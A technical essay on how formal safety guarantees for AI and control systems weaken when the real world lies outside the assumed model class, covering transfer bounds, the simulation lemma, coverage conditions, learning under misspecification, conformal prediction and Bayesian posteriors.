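# How formal safety guarantees degrade when reality lies outside the assumed model class

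## Formal guarantees, model classes and what it means for one to degrade

A formal safety guarantee is a theorem that a system, such as an autopilot, a robot or an AI agent, will avoid a specified harm. Engineers prove it from a description of the system and its surroundings, either by hand or with software that checks each step. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposed extending this method to powerful AI systems. A *world model* would describe how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a *safety specification* would define which effects are acceptable, and a *verifier* would produce a proof of safety, or a bound on the probability of harm, relative to both.

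The weak point is the word "relative". The description is somebody's account of the world, and the world may differ from it.

### The conditional form

Write $M$ for the *model class*, the set of possible worlds over which the proof ranges, and $S$ for the specification. Nearly every guarantee of this kind takes one of two forms:

- for every world $w$ in $M$, the system satisfies $S$ in $w$;
- for every world $w$ in $M$, the system violates $S$ in $w$ with probability at most $\delta$.

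"All roads on which the car can brake at 8 m/s² or harder" is a model class, $M$. If the real road has iced over and lies outside $M$, the theorem is still true, because it only concerns roads in $M$, but it doesn't establish whether the car will stop in time. Mitsch and Platzer (2016), in *ModelPlex*, a method for checking verified controllers while they run, write that the proved properties hold if the real system fits the model, and that otherwise "all bets are off." Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, adds that the fit can lapse after deployment as users, institutions and the system itself change, so someone has to keep checking it.

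Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, wrote the missing step as a formula. Let $\hat G$ be the guarantee proved for a model $m$, $G$ the corresponding property of the real system $w$, and $A$ the assumption that ties the two together. Then, leaving out their terms for training data and operating conditions,

$$(m \models \hat G) \wedge A \Rightarrow (w \models G).$$

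A proof supplies only the first term. The three researchers then extracted 423 assumptions from 104 papers on computer-controlled physical systems. Modelling assumptions made up 53.8% of the labels they assigned, while sensing and perception together made up 8.5%. They read this low share as a sign that many papers leave sensor reliability unstated.

An old false alarm shows how much can depend on $A$. On October 5, 1960, the American early-warning station at Thule, Greenland, signalled a large Soviet missile attack because the moon had risen and was reflecting the station's radar. The people assessing the threat thought an attack unlikely (Khrushchev was in New York), and nobody fired back. Smith (1985) pointed out in *The Limits of Correctness* that proving the warning program correct would probably not have helped, because the designers' model had left out the moon's reflection. He argued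 that verification relates a program to a model, and that no theory covers the remaining step from the model to the world.

### Being wrong, and by how much

*Realizability* is the assumption that the true world is in the model class. A Bayesian learner spreads probability over a set of hypotheses and updates it as data come in. If there are countably many hypotheses, realizability means that the true one starts with a probability above zero, which game theorists call a *grain of truth*. For example, a learner might consider 101 possible chances that a coin lands heads (0%, 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%) and give each a starting probability of 1/101. If the coin's true chance of heads is 60%, realizability holds.

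*Misspecification* is the failure of realizability, meaning that no member of the class is the true world. This learner's class is misspecified if the coin has a 60.5% chance of heads. It is also misspecified if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, because all 101 hypotheses treat the flips as independent. In that case, the learner's estimate will hover around 50% even though the next flip is certain.

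Clearly these two errors differ in size, and there are two standard ways to measure them. *Total variation distance* is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event, $\max_E |P(E) - Q(E)|$. If the true chance of heads is 60% and the model's is 50%, the distance is 0.1. *KL divergence* is the average log-likelihood lost per observation by predicting with the model $Q$ instead of the true distribution $P$:

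$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_x P(x)\ln\frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}.$$

For the same coin it comes to $0.6\ln 1.2 + 0.4\ln 0.8 \approx 0.020$ per flip.

The two measures can differ greatly. Suppose a car's brakes fail on one trip in a thousand and the model gives failure a probability of zero. The total variation distance is 0.001, while the KL divergence is infinite. The total variation distance is useful for someone who wants to know how far off the model's probability of an accident on a single trip could be. The KL divergence is more informative about a learner whose hypotheses all rule out brake failure. When the brakes fail, every hypothesis has given the event probability zero, so Bayes' rule would require dividing by zero and the posterior is undefined.

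### Failures of other kinds

Accidents with verified systems have causes besides misspecification, and the remedies differ.

The proof itself may be faulty, in which case the conditional statement is not established, even for worlds inside $M$. This has become rarer since software began to check proofs, but checkers can have bugs too. In July 2026, a bug in Lean, a widely used proof checker, led it to accept a forged disproof of the Collatz conjecture, a famous claim about whole numbers. Brossard (2026) described the bug in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* after it was repaired.

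The specification may also fail to capture what its writers meant. Smith's example is a program that must factor a number $C$ by producing $A$ and $B$ with $A \times B = C$. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14, and the proof of correctness is sound. If the programmer then requires that neither factor be 1, the program could return −1 and −14. Improving the model of the world would not fix this, because the world already behaves as the model describes.

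A learner can also have the right model class but too little data. Someone who flips a fair coin ten times may well see seven heads and estimate the chance of heads at 70%. With more flips that error shrinks, and after ten thousand the estimate will typically be within about half a percentage point of the true value. The learner facing the alternating coin gets no such benefit from more data. Under misspecification, the posterior (the learner's probabilities after seeing the data) need not even converge.

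In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) spent more than eight months looking for errors in three programs that keep data consistent across several servers, all with machine-checked proofs. They found 16 bugs. Two were in specifications and three in the verification tools. The other eleven were in the thin layer of unverified code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, where the developers had assumed something false about the surroundings. In one case the algorithm was designed for a reliable network, but the servers exchanged updates through a protocol that can deliver a packet twice, and a duplicate could overwrite new data with old. They found no bugs in the protocols that the proofs covered. Three research prototypes are a small sample, but most of the bugs in them arose because the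 real environment lay outside $M$.

A single program can have more than one of these. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, Kiran Gopinathan described feeding random inputs to a verified version of zlib, a data-compression library, and finding two flaws. One was a missing specification, and the other was a memory error in the software that runs Lean programs, which the proof had assumed to be correct.

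### Why the true world is seldom in the class

Realizability is a demanding assumption partly because the world is so large. A learner that starts by treating every conceivable environment as possible has no basis for generalising from what it has seen, so it needs a restricted class, and one that a computer can handle. Nobody expects such a class to contain an exact description of the physical world.

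An agent that is part of the world it models faces a further difficulty. Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant observe in *Embedded Agency* (2019) that an exact model of the world would have to include an exact model of the agent, which would have to be as big as the whole agent. Brittany Gelb, in the post *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment*, uses the term *irreflexivity* for the general limit that an agent cannot specify a hypothesis of greater computational complexity than itself. A world that contains the agent and much else is more complex than the agent, so the agent cannot specify an exact hypothesis of it.

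Size alone does not settle the argument, because a program can contain its own complete source code. An agent can likewise store a finite description of a world that includes itself without contradiction. The problem arises when the agent tries to simulate that world in full detail, because the simulated agent must run the same simulation, which contains another simulated agent, and so on without end. Irreflexivity is therefore better understood as a limit on what an agent can compute than on what it can store.

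Some limits on prediction hold regardless of computing power. David Wolpert proved in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge* (2017) that even a deterministic universe could not contain an intellect that reliably predicts the universe's future state before it occurs. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of mapping a road still under construction when the builders will see the map and deliberately build the road differently, so that no map can be accurate.

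By contrast, *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein, 2016) constructs a class of environments that includes other agents reasoning over that same class, so each agent has a grain of truth about the others. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) extends the idea to agents that also predict their own actions. Both constructions rely on a reflective oracle, an idealised device that answers questions about programs that may themselves consult it. They show that it is logically possible for agents to model one another, but they provide little assurance for anyone building a real machine.

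A commenter on Gelb's post raised a different doubt, that a learner may not need to simulate the truth in order to learn it. Suppose an unknown function assigns a number to every network of points and links, and it can only be one of two functions. The first gives the size of the largest group of points that are all linked to each other, and the second gives the size of the largest group with no links between them. As far as anyone knows, both are infeasible to compute on large networks. But a learner that can choose its own questions can tell them apart by asking for the function's value on a single network of $n$ points that are all linked to each other. The answer is $n$ for the first function and 1 for the second.

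The answer in the comments was that this is true but mostly immaterial. Outside contrived cases, a class that is feasible to learn rarely contains hypotheses that are infeasible to evaluate, and it is very implausible that any class could be specifiable in practice, feasible to learn and also contain an exact description of the universe. That seems right. A safety argument also usually needs the learner's predictions as well as the correct hypothesis, and a learner that has identified the correct function still cannot compute it on a large network it encounters later.

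Some guarantees can still hold when the model is incomplete. A Bayesian learner of the usual kind needs a hypothesis that gives the right probability to everything it will observe, but a proof about a car needs only a lower bound on the braking and doesn't depend on the colour of the wall. Dalrymple and colleagues say that a world model need not be complete, provided it covers, and preferably overstates, the effects that matter to the specification. They also reply to sceptics that any strategy for safe AI rests on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. But an explicit assumption can be just as false as a tacit one, so the size of the error still matters.

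### A car with weak brakes

A car is travelling at 20 m/s towards a wall 30 m ahead. Its engineers assume that the brakes deliver a steady deceleration of at least 8 m/s² and prove that the car never touches the wall. The proof is that a car at speed $v$ with deceleration $a$ stops within $v^2/2a$, which here is at most $400/16 = 25$ m. If the brakes are too weak to stop the car within the distance $d$ to the wall, it hits the wall at a speed of $\sqrt{v^2 - 2ad}$.

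| Actual braking (m/s²) | Distance needed (m) | Outcome | Impact speed (m/s) | Kinetic energy left at the wall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25.0 | stops 5 m short | none | none |
| 7 | 28.6 | stops 1.4 m short | none | none |
| 6.67 | 30.0 | stops just at the wall | none | none |
| 6 | 33.3 | hits | 6.3 | 10% |
| 3 | 66.7 | hits | 14.8 | 55% |

If the brakes deliver only 7 m/s², the model is wrong but the car is still safe. The *margin* is the amount of error the system can absorb before anything bad happens, in this case the 1.33 m/s² between the assumed 8 and the 6.67 at which the car just stops in time. This margin is not part of the theorem. It exists because the engineers had more road than they needed, and other kinds of error use it up too. At 8 m/s², the car has 5 m to spare, enough to cover a delay of 0.25 seconds before the brakes engage, but at 7 m/s² it has room for a delay of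 only 0.07 seconds.

The *threshold* is the point at which the yes-or-no property "never touches the wall" becomes false, a deceleration of 6.67 m/s². *Severity* is how bad the outcome is beyond that point. Measured by impact speed, severity climbs steeply at first. Brakes that fall short of the threshold by 0.1 m/s², about 1.5%, already mean a collision at 2.4 m/s. Measured by kinetic energy, severity grows in proportion to the shortfall, and the same brakes leave 1.5% of the original energy. If the wall were replaced by a cliff edge, the threshold would stay the same, but severity would jump as soon as the brakes fell short of it, since going over at 2.4 m/s is hardly better than going over at 15 m/s.

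Let $e$ be the model error, here the number of m/s² by which the braking falls short of 8. A guarantee *degrades gracefully* if the loss of safety is at most $g(e)$, where $g$ is a known function that goes to zero as $e$ does. The loss might be an impact speed, or the amount by which the probability of a violation exceeds the promised $\delta$. A guarantee *degrades catastrophically* if an arbitrarily small error, or one just past a threshold, can remove it altogether.

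The car's guarantee degrades gracefully if the loss is impact speed, but catastrophically if the loss is whether the car touches the wall. Impact speed is zero up to $e = 1.33$ and then rises as $\sqrt{60(e - 1.33)}$ until the brakes fail completely, whereas the car touches the wall as soon as $e$ exceeds 1.33. If the engineers had left no spare road and proved the theorem for exactly 6.67 m/s², the smallest shortfall would have broken it. Calling a guarantee graceful therefore means little without naming the loss and the kind of error.

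The function $g$ also depends on modelling assumptions. The square-root formula assumes steady deceleration and brakes that engage immediately, so the graceful bound is a guarantee over a second, wider model class and may not hold outside it. Mitsch and Platzer accept that this applies to their own method too, and that no guarantee of safety is possible if the real system may be arbitrarily far from the model.

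## How model error turns into lost safety

The car with weak brakes made one manoeuvre, and its model had one wrong number. Most systems that need a guarantee act thousands of times, each time starting from the state the last action produced, and their models can be slightly wrong at every step. How fast these small errors add up depends on how they are measured and on the system's controller.

### From one step to many

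Let $P(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the true probabilities of the next state when a system in state $s$ takes action $a$, and let $Q(\cdot\mid s,a)$ be the model's. Suppose the total variation distance between them is at most $\varepsilon$ for every state and action, and the system follows the same *policy*, or rule for choosing actions, in the model and in the world. How much can the probability of a violation within $n$ steps differ between the model and the world?

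The usual proof is a *coupling* argument, which runs the model and the world side by side and lets them share as much randomness as possible. Two distributions at distance $\varepsilon$ have $1-\varepsilon$ of their probability in common. One can therefore draw the two next states together so that each has the right distribution on its own and they coincide with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$. If they coincide, the policy takes the same action in both, and the argument repeats. After $n$ steps the two histories are still identical with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, and identical histories contain the same violations. Hence

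$$|P(\text{violation}) - Q(\text{violation})| \le 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n \le n\varepsilon.$$

The second inequality holds because there are $n$ chances to separate, each with probability at most $\varepsilon$, so the total probability is at most $n\varepsilon$. If a proof bounds the risk in the model by $\delta$, the real risk is at most $\delta + 1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$. For any fixed $n$, the added term goes to zero with $\varepsilon$, so a small enough $\varepsilon$ weakens the guarantee only slightly.

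Bian and Abate (2017), in *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, proved a bound of this form for any property that depends only on the first $n$ steps, and showed that no tighter bound holds in general. Their example compares a system that never fails with one that fails with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step. The second system's probability of failing within $n$ steps is exactly $1-(1-\varepsilon)^n$.

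Here is what remains of a proof of perfect safety when $\varepsilon = 0.0001$:

| Steps | Guaranteed probability of safety, $(1-\varepsilon)^n$ | Simpler bound, $1-n\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.990 | 0.990 |
| 1,000 | 0.905 | 0.900 |
| 10,000 | 0.37 | 0 |
| 100,000 | 0.00005 | none |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second reaches 10,000 steps in under 17 minutes. To keep the loss below 1% over that time, its model would need an $\varepsilon$ of about one in a million.

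This is the worst case, and real errors partly cancel. Bian and Abate also modelled the weather at a resort, dividing a continuous humidity scale into 1,000 intervals, and computed the chance of two consecutive rainy days within three days. Their bound on the error was 0.003, and the actual error was 0.0004.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the same formula in a footnote. They write that if the world model is wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$ per step, a policy proved safe in the model should be safe in the world with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^n$. Because their $\varepsilon$ is a degree of belief, the formula needs $\varepsilon$ to limit the chance of an error at each step *given that none has occurred before*, a condition that the coupling argument satisfies automatically. Suppose the model is certain to be wrong at exactly one of 10,000 steps, and each step is equally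 likely. The chance of error per step is 0.0001, so the formula gives 0.37, but the chance of getting through without an error is zero. If instead the model is either right throughout or wrong throughout, with a 0.0001 chance of the latter, the chance of no error stays at 0.9999 for any number of steps. So anyone who uses the formula with subjective probabilities has to consider how errors at different steps are related.

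Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards which actions to take, has a close relative of the transfer bound called the *simulation lemma*. It concerns a policy's *value*, the expected sum of its rewards, where a reward $t$ steps ahead counts for $\gamma^t$ and the discount factor $\gamma$ is below 1. If the rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the agent knows them, the value in the model and the value in the world differ by at most

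$$\frac{\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The quantity $1/(1-\gamma)$ acts as an effective horizon, measured in steps, so this error grows with the square of the horizon, while the bound on violations grows at most linearly in $n$. The rates differ because a run counts as failed only once in the violation bound, whereas a wrong step can reduce reward at every later step.

The lemma is also looser than necessary. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.02$, it allows an error of 198, although no policy can have a value above 100. Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, traced this to proofs that add another $\varepsilon$ of misplaced probability at every step, even after the total has reached 1. They instead tracked how much the two distributions still overlap, as in the coupling argument. This gave a bound of 66 for the same numbers, and they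 proved that the bound is exact in the worst case.

All of this depends on measuring the one-step error properly. Several earlier papers used a definition of closeness that links states into a row when each behaves almost like the next, then compares only the chance of entering the row as a whole. The two ends of the row can lead to opposite outcomes, yet a system that jumps to one end counts as close to a system that jumps to the other. Bian and Abate showed that the chance of reaching some state within two steps can then be 0 in one system and 1 in the other, for any $\varepsilon$ above zero, so even a tiny error under this definition can mean a total loss of safety.

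### Small risks disappear in the bound

Suppose a proof shows that, under the model, the probability of an accident during a task is at most one in a billion, and the model's distribution over whole tasks is within 0.001 of the true one in total variation. The transfer bound then certifies a risk of at most 0.001000001. Almost all of that comes from the model error, so proving a risk of one in a trillion instead would barely change the certified figure. The bound has to add the full model error because total variation limits how much probability is misplaced but not which outcomes it belongs to, and all of the misplaced 0.001 could belong to accidents.

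A multiplicative bound avoids this. Suppose that, for every possible course of events, the true probability is at most $R$ times the model's. Then the true risk is at most $R$ times the proved risk, and with $R = 2$ one in a billion becomes two in a billion. The price shows over long runs, since a ratio of up to $r$ at each step can grow to $r^n$:

| Largest ratio per step | $R$ after 10,000 steps | Certified risk, if the proved risk is $10^{-9}$ |
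|---|---|---|
| 1.0001 | 2.7 | $2.7\times10^{-9}$ |
| 1.001 | 22,000 | $2.2\times10^{-5}$ |
| 1.01 | $10^{43}$ | none |

It is also much harder to establish. The model has to give a positive probability to everything that can happen, which the model without brake failures did not, and it must never greatly underestimate the probability of a rare disaster. Checking by observation whether a one-in-a-billion event is really a two-in-a-billion event takes billions of trials. Engineers would have to justify the ratio using what they know of the mechanism, or deliberately overstate the hazards in the model.

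An intermediate option is to bound the *χ²-divergence*, which is the average, under the model $Q$, of the squared relative error $(P/Q - 1)^2$, where $P$ is the true distribution. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the true and modelled probabilities of an accident differ by at most $\sqrt{\chi^2 \cdot Q(\text{accident})}$. With a divergence of 0.001 and a proved risk of one in a billion, the difference is at most one in a million. This bound is a thousand times tighter than the one from total variation, but it still allows a true risk about a thousand times higher than the proved one.

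### Where the planner goes

The transfer bound assumed that $\varepsilon$ holds for every state and action. If that were true, planning with a wrong model would be fairly safe, because Lobel and Parr note that the model's best policy loses at most twice the simulation bound compared with the truly best policy. But engineers rarely know the largest error and usually have only the average error on data that human drivers or an older controller may have produced.

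A bound on the average model error can be enough if the average is taken over the right states and actions. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) contains a simulation lemma in which $\varepsilon$ is the average error over the states and actions that the policy would visit in the model, so errors elsewhere do not affect the bound. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a version that uses the average error on the training data and adds a term for how far the new policy departs from the one that collected the data.

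*Coverage conditions* limit how far a policy can depart from the training data. A common one requires that the policy visit no state-action pair more than $C$ times as often as the training data did. The average model error along the policy's path is then at most $C$ times the average error on the data. Suppose a road junction makes up 0.1% of the training data, and the model is off by 0.1 there and exact everywhere else. The average error on the data is 0.0001. A policy that spends half its time at the junction has $C = 500$ and an average error of 0.05. If the data never included the junction, $C$ is infinite, and even zero error on the data gives no information about the model's error there.

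A planner makes model error more dangerous because it searches for plans with high predicted value, and a plan can have a high predicted value because the model is wrong about it. Suppose 999 of 1,000 plans have a 1% risk of a crash, which the model predicts correctly, and the other has a 50% risk, which the model predicts as zero. The model's average error across the plans is only 0.0005, and a randomly chosen plan crashes about 1% of the time. But a planner that minimises predicted risk will always choose the plan with the 50% risk.

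Choosing the plan that looks best favours plans whose value the model overestimates, even when its errors are small and unbiased. If 1,000 plans are equally good and the model's errors about them are independent, normally distributed and zero on average, the plan that looks best will look better than it is by about 3.2 standard deviations of the error. Searching more plans raises that figure. Optimising a learned reward function has the same selection effect.

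Dann, Mansour and Mohri (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning*, argue that average predictive accuracy is the wrong target for training a simulator. They set up a game in which one player adjusts the simulator and an adversary looks for the policy whose value the simulator misjudges most. The adversary's search is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem, with the simulator's one-step error, as measured by a trained critic, as the reward. In their continuous-control experiments, the method reduced prediction error in the regions that mattered for planning by a factor of 1.5 to 2.2, and policies trained only in simulation came close to the best real performance. The guarantee still includes a coverage constant, and the adversary needs real data from the places where the simulator fails, which is hard to collect if those places are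 dangerous.

Dann and colleagues also give the opposite example, a simulator that leaves out a television showing static in the background. It predicts camera images very poorly but gets the value of every policy right. Total variation over everything observable would give this simulator a large $\varepsilon$, so a large $\varepsilon$ does not by itself show that a system is unsafe.

### Errors that grow on their own

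Total variation is a poor measure of model error for machines that move almost deterministically. If the model predicts that a drone is at 1.000 m and it is actually at 1.001 m, the predicted and true distributions don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1, the maximum. It makes more sense to measure the error in millimetres and work out how it grows.

Suppose the model misplaces the next position by at most $c$, and the dynamics multiply any existing gap by at most $L$ per step. After $n$ steps the gap is at most

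$$c\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{n-1}).$$

Asadi, Misra and Littman derived a similar sum in *Lipschitz Continuity in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2018). If $c$ is 1 mm, the gap never exceeds 10 mm with $L = 0.9$, but after 100 steps it can reach 100 mm with $L = 1$ and 138 metres with $L = 1.1$. For any fixed number of steps the bound still shrinks with $c$, so it technically degrades gracefully. But in the unstable case, $L = 1.1$, halving $c$ delays the point at which the bound reaches a given size by only about seven steps.

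Feedback can make a machine and its controller stable together even where the machine alone is not, because the controller measures the real position at each step and steers back towards its target. A long forecast made without new measurements has no such correction.

### Learning from a class that is slightly wrong

The discussion so far has assumed a finished model with a known error. A learner still has to find a good model or policy within a class that its designers chose, and this search can fail even when the class is only slightly misspecified.

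Theorists have studied this most closely for linear classes. Each state and action has $d$ numbers, its *features*, and the learner assumes that the expected reward from an action is a weighted sum of them. Let $\eta$ be the largest gap between the truth and the best weighted sum. Du, Kakade and colleagues (2019) proved in *Is a Good Representation Sufficient for Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* that a small $\eta$ is not enough for learning from a reasonable number of trials.

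In one example, an agent moves down a tree of depth $H$, going left or right at each level, and only one end point gives a reward of 1. Without a hint, the agent can only try the end points one after another. Each state has a random feature vector of length 1. In many dimensions such vectors are nearly perpendicular, so using the winning state's own vector as the weights gives that state a score of 1 and all others a score near 0. The model class therefore contains an almost perfect approximation of the truth. This doesn't help the agent, because for every other end point the class also contains weights that would fit equally well if that end point were the winning one, and the agent can't tell from the features which weights are correct.

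Finding the reward takes at least $\min\{2^H, \exp(d\eta^2/16)\}$ trials, up to a constant factor. For $H = 30$ and $d = 100{,}000$, this expression is about 2 at $\eta = 0.01$, six million at $\eta = 0.05$ and a billion at $\eta = 0.1$. The bound becomes exponential in $H$ once $\eta$ is of order $\sqrt{H/d}$. Earlier work had shown that a modest number of trials suffices in deterministic systems like this one when the features are exact.

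The same lower bound applies to learners that model the transitions, if each transition probability is within $\eta$ of a linear prediction. Du and colleagues point out that learners can tolerate errors when the predictions are close in total variation, which is a much stronger condition. With 1,000 possible next states, every predicted probability can be within 0.001 of the truth while the total variation distance is 0.5.

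Van Roy and Dong replied in *Comments on the Du-Kakade-Wang-Yang Lower Bounds* (2019) that the example relies on uninformative features, and that an agent can learn efficiently if the linear approximation is accurate enough. Du and colleagues had already answered part of this by showing that almost any choice of features produces a hard case for the tree. But the tree is an unusual problem, because only the winning end point earns any reward. The lower bound shows that a small $\eta$ is not enough to guarantee efficient learning, but it doesn't show that learning usually fails.

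*Learning with Good Feature Representations in Bandits and in RL* (Lattimore, Szepesvári and Weisz, 2019) shows what a learner can still achieve when $\eta$ is small. In the simplest setting, the learner tests actions one at a time and must then name a good one. The paper proves that about $4d\log\log d + 16$ well-chosen tests are enough to come within roughly $2\eta(1+\sqrt{2d})$ of the best action, however many actions there are. Coming within a small multiple of $\eta$ itself can require testing nearly all of them. The factor $\sqrt{d}$ arises because each test result can be off the linear pattern by $\eta$, and these errors add up when the learner extrapolates to untested actions.

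Suppose the reward is the probability of avoiding an accident, with $d = 50$ and $\eta = 0.01$, so the approximation is accurate to within one percentage point. After about 290 tests, the learner is guaranteed to choose an action whose probability of avoiding an accident is at most 22 percentage points below that of the safest action.

The loss from model error does not go away with time. When the learner chooses repeatedly, the bound on its total shortfall includes a term proportional to $\eta\sqrt{d}$ times the number of rounds (with a logarithmic factor). *Is Pure Exploitation Sufficient in Exogenous MDPs with Linear Function Approximation?* (2026) has the same pattern. There, the loss from learning grows with the square root of the number of episodes, while the loss from misspecification grows in direct proportion to the number of episodes.

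Ordinary prediction is easier when the test cases come from the same distribution as the training data. Lattimore and colleagues note that the average squared error then tends to the order of $\eta^2$, without the factor $d$. The difference is again that this error is averaged over given cases, whereas an optimiser picks a single case.

Even ordinary prediction suffers when the test cases come from a different distribution than the training data. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, call this effect *misspecification amplification*. In their example, the class contains only two predictors. One is off by 0.01 everywhere. The other is exact on 99% of the training data and off by slightly less than 0.1 on the remaining 1%. The second has a slightly smaller mean squared error, so least squares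 selects it, even with infinite data. If the system is then deployed only in the 1% region, where $C = 100$, the selected predictor's squared error is about 100 times the other's.

They also found a remedy, *disagreement-based regression*, which compares each pair of predictors only on the points where their outputs differ by more than a set threshold. This prevents a predictor from making up for one large error with many tiny advantages elsewhere. With enough data, the error returns to the order of $\eta^2$, whatever the value of $C$. The method works only if some predictor in the class is close to the truth at every point. If the best predictor is close only on average over the training data, no learner that must choose from the class can avoid the amplification.

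Model error can also be amplified in models that generate long sequences, such as language models. In *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025) studied learners that fit a sequence one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and their results also cover agents that imitate an expert's actions. The error of the standard method, maximum likelihood, does not grow with the sequence length $H$ under realizability, but under misspecification it can be $H$ times the error of the best model in the class, or worse.

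*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with one adjustable number $\theta$ between 0 and 1. In most situations the tokens are fair coin flips, which $\theta = 0$ describes exactly. In one situation out of $H$, every token is a 1, and a larger $\theta$ fits better. This rare situation contributes $H$ badly predicted tokens, so fitting by maximum likelihood gives $\theta = 1$, which slightly biases the predictions for all the common coin flips. For $H = 1{,}000$, the squared Hellinger distance (a measure of error that ranges from 0 to 2) is 0.002 at $\theta = 0$ and about 0.06 at the fitted value, about thirty times as much. At $H = 10{,}000$ the factor is about 300.

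Jiang and colleagues found an efficient algorithm that reduces the worst-case factor to order $\sqrt{H}$ for a class of linear models with two possible tokens. Under a standard assumption of complexity theory, no efficient algorithm that must return a member of the class can do better in general. The extra factor disappears if some model in the class gives every sequence at least half its true probability, which is a likelihood-ratio condition like the one that protects small risks. Rohatgi and colleagues report a similar exception for closeness in χ²-divergence.

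### Prediction intervals when the data drift

*Conformal prediction* loses its guarantee in a more orderly way. The method takes any predictor, records its errors on a set of calibration cases, and draws an interval around each new prediction wide enough to have covered, say, 90% of those errors, with a small correction for sample size. If the calibration and new cases are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, the interval contains the true value with probability at least 90%. This holds however inaccurate the predictor is, though larger errors make the intervals wider.

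Barber, Candès and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, worked out what happens when the cases are not exchangeable. For a target error rate $\alpha$ and independent cases,

$$\Pr(\text{the interval contains the truth}) \ge 1-\alpha-2\sum_i \tilde w_i\, d_i,$$

where $d_i$ is the total variation distance between calibration case $i$ and the new case, and $\tilde w_i$ is the share of weight that the user gave to case $i$ in advance. The loss of coverage is an explicit average of distances, with no factor for dimension or for the ratio $C$.

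Suppose a user calibrates on the last 200 days, with one case per day, and the distribution moves by at most 0.0005 a day. If all the cases have equal weight, coverage can drop from 90% to 80%. If the user keeps only the last 20 days, coverage can drop no lower than 89%, but an interval based on 20 cases is less stable.

The bound is additive, so a drift of 0.01 would far exceed a target error rate of one in a million. It covers one prediction at a time, and the chance of at least one miss over a long run can be far higher. The user also has to supply the distances, which can seldom be estimated from the data. If a planner takes the system into a situation unlike anything in the calibration data, the distances are close to 1 and the guaranteed coverage falls to zero.

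## What Bayesian learning does when no hypothesis is true

Anyone using a conformal bound has to supply the size of the model error. A Bayesian learner instead shifts probability towards the hypotheses that have predicted the data well. This works very well if one of its hypotheses is true. If none is, the learner still does about as well as its best hypothesis, but only by one particular measure, and even the best hypothesis may be bad.

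### From an absolute guarantee to a relative one

Let $w_h$ be the prior probability of hypothesis $h$, and $P_h(x_{1:n})$ the probability that $h$ gives to the first $n$ observations. The learner predicts with the weighted average of its hypotheses, so for every $h$

$$Q(x_{1:n}) = \sum_{h'} w_{h'} P_{h'}(x_{1:n}) \;\ge\; w_h P_h(x_{1:n}).$$

A learner's *log-loss* is the sum of $-\ln p$ over the probabilities $p$ it gave to what happened. The inequality implies that the learner's log-loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\ln(1/w_h)$, whatever the data.

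If $h$ is the true world, this guarantee implies that the total expected KL divergence between the truth and the learner's predictions, over infinitely many observations, is at most $\ln(1/w_h)$. For the learner with 101 equally likely coin biases, that is 4.6 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Since the total is finite, the expected divergence per flip must go to zero.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a stronger result in 1962, the *merging of opinions* theorem. Under realizability, the learner's probabilities for all future events, however distant, approach the true ones with probability one. Gelb adds in *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* that for an agent, the theorem covers only the policy it follows. The agent may stay wrong about what would have happened if it had acted differently.

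*Posterior consistency* concerns the hypotheses themselves and means that, with enough data, nearly all the posterior probability lies arbitrarily close to the truth. This holds for the 101 coins, but not for every class. David Freedman showed in 1963 that it can fail when an observation has infinitely many possible values, even if the prior gives positive probability to every neighbourhood of the truth.

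When no hypothesis is true, the inequality still holds for every $h$, including the best one in the class, so the learner's log-loss stays within a constant of that hypothesis's log-loss. Any stronger guarantee requires further assumptions.

### Concentration on the closest hypothesis

Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, give a short derivation of where the posterior goes. Take two hypotheses and independent observations from a true distribution $P$. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds by the ratio of the two likelihoods at each observation, and by the law of large numbers the average log-ratio settles down. After $n$ observations the odds are roughly

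$$\frac{w_1}{w_2}\exp\big(n\,[\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_2)-\mathrm{KL}(P\|P_1)]\big).$$

If the first hypothesis is closer to the truth by only 0.01 nats per observation, 1,000 observations favour it by about 22,000 to one, even if both hypotheses are false.

R. H. Berk studied this limit in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart proved a version for classes with infinitely many parameters in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (2006). They assume independent observations from one distribution and a closest hypothesis at finite KL divergence. The prior must also put enough probability near that hypothesis, and the class must not be too complex, under a definition of complexity they had to change for misspecified models. *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples showing that the usual assumption about the prior is not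 enough by itself.

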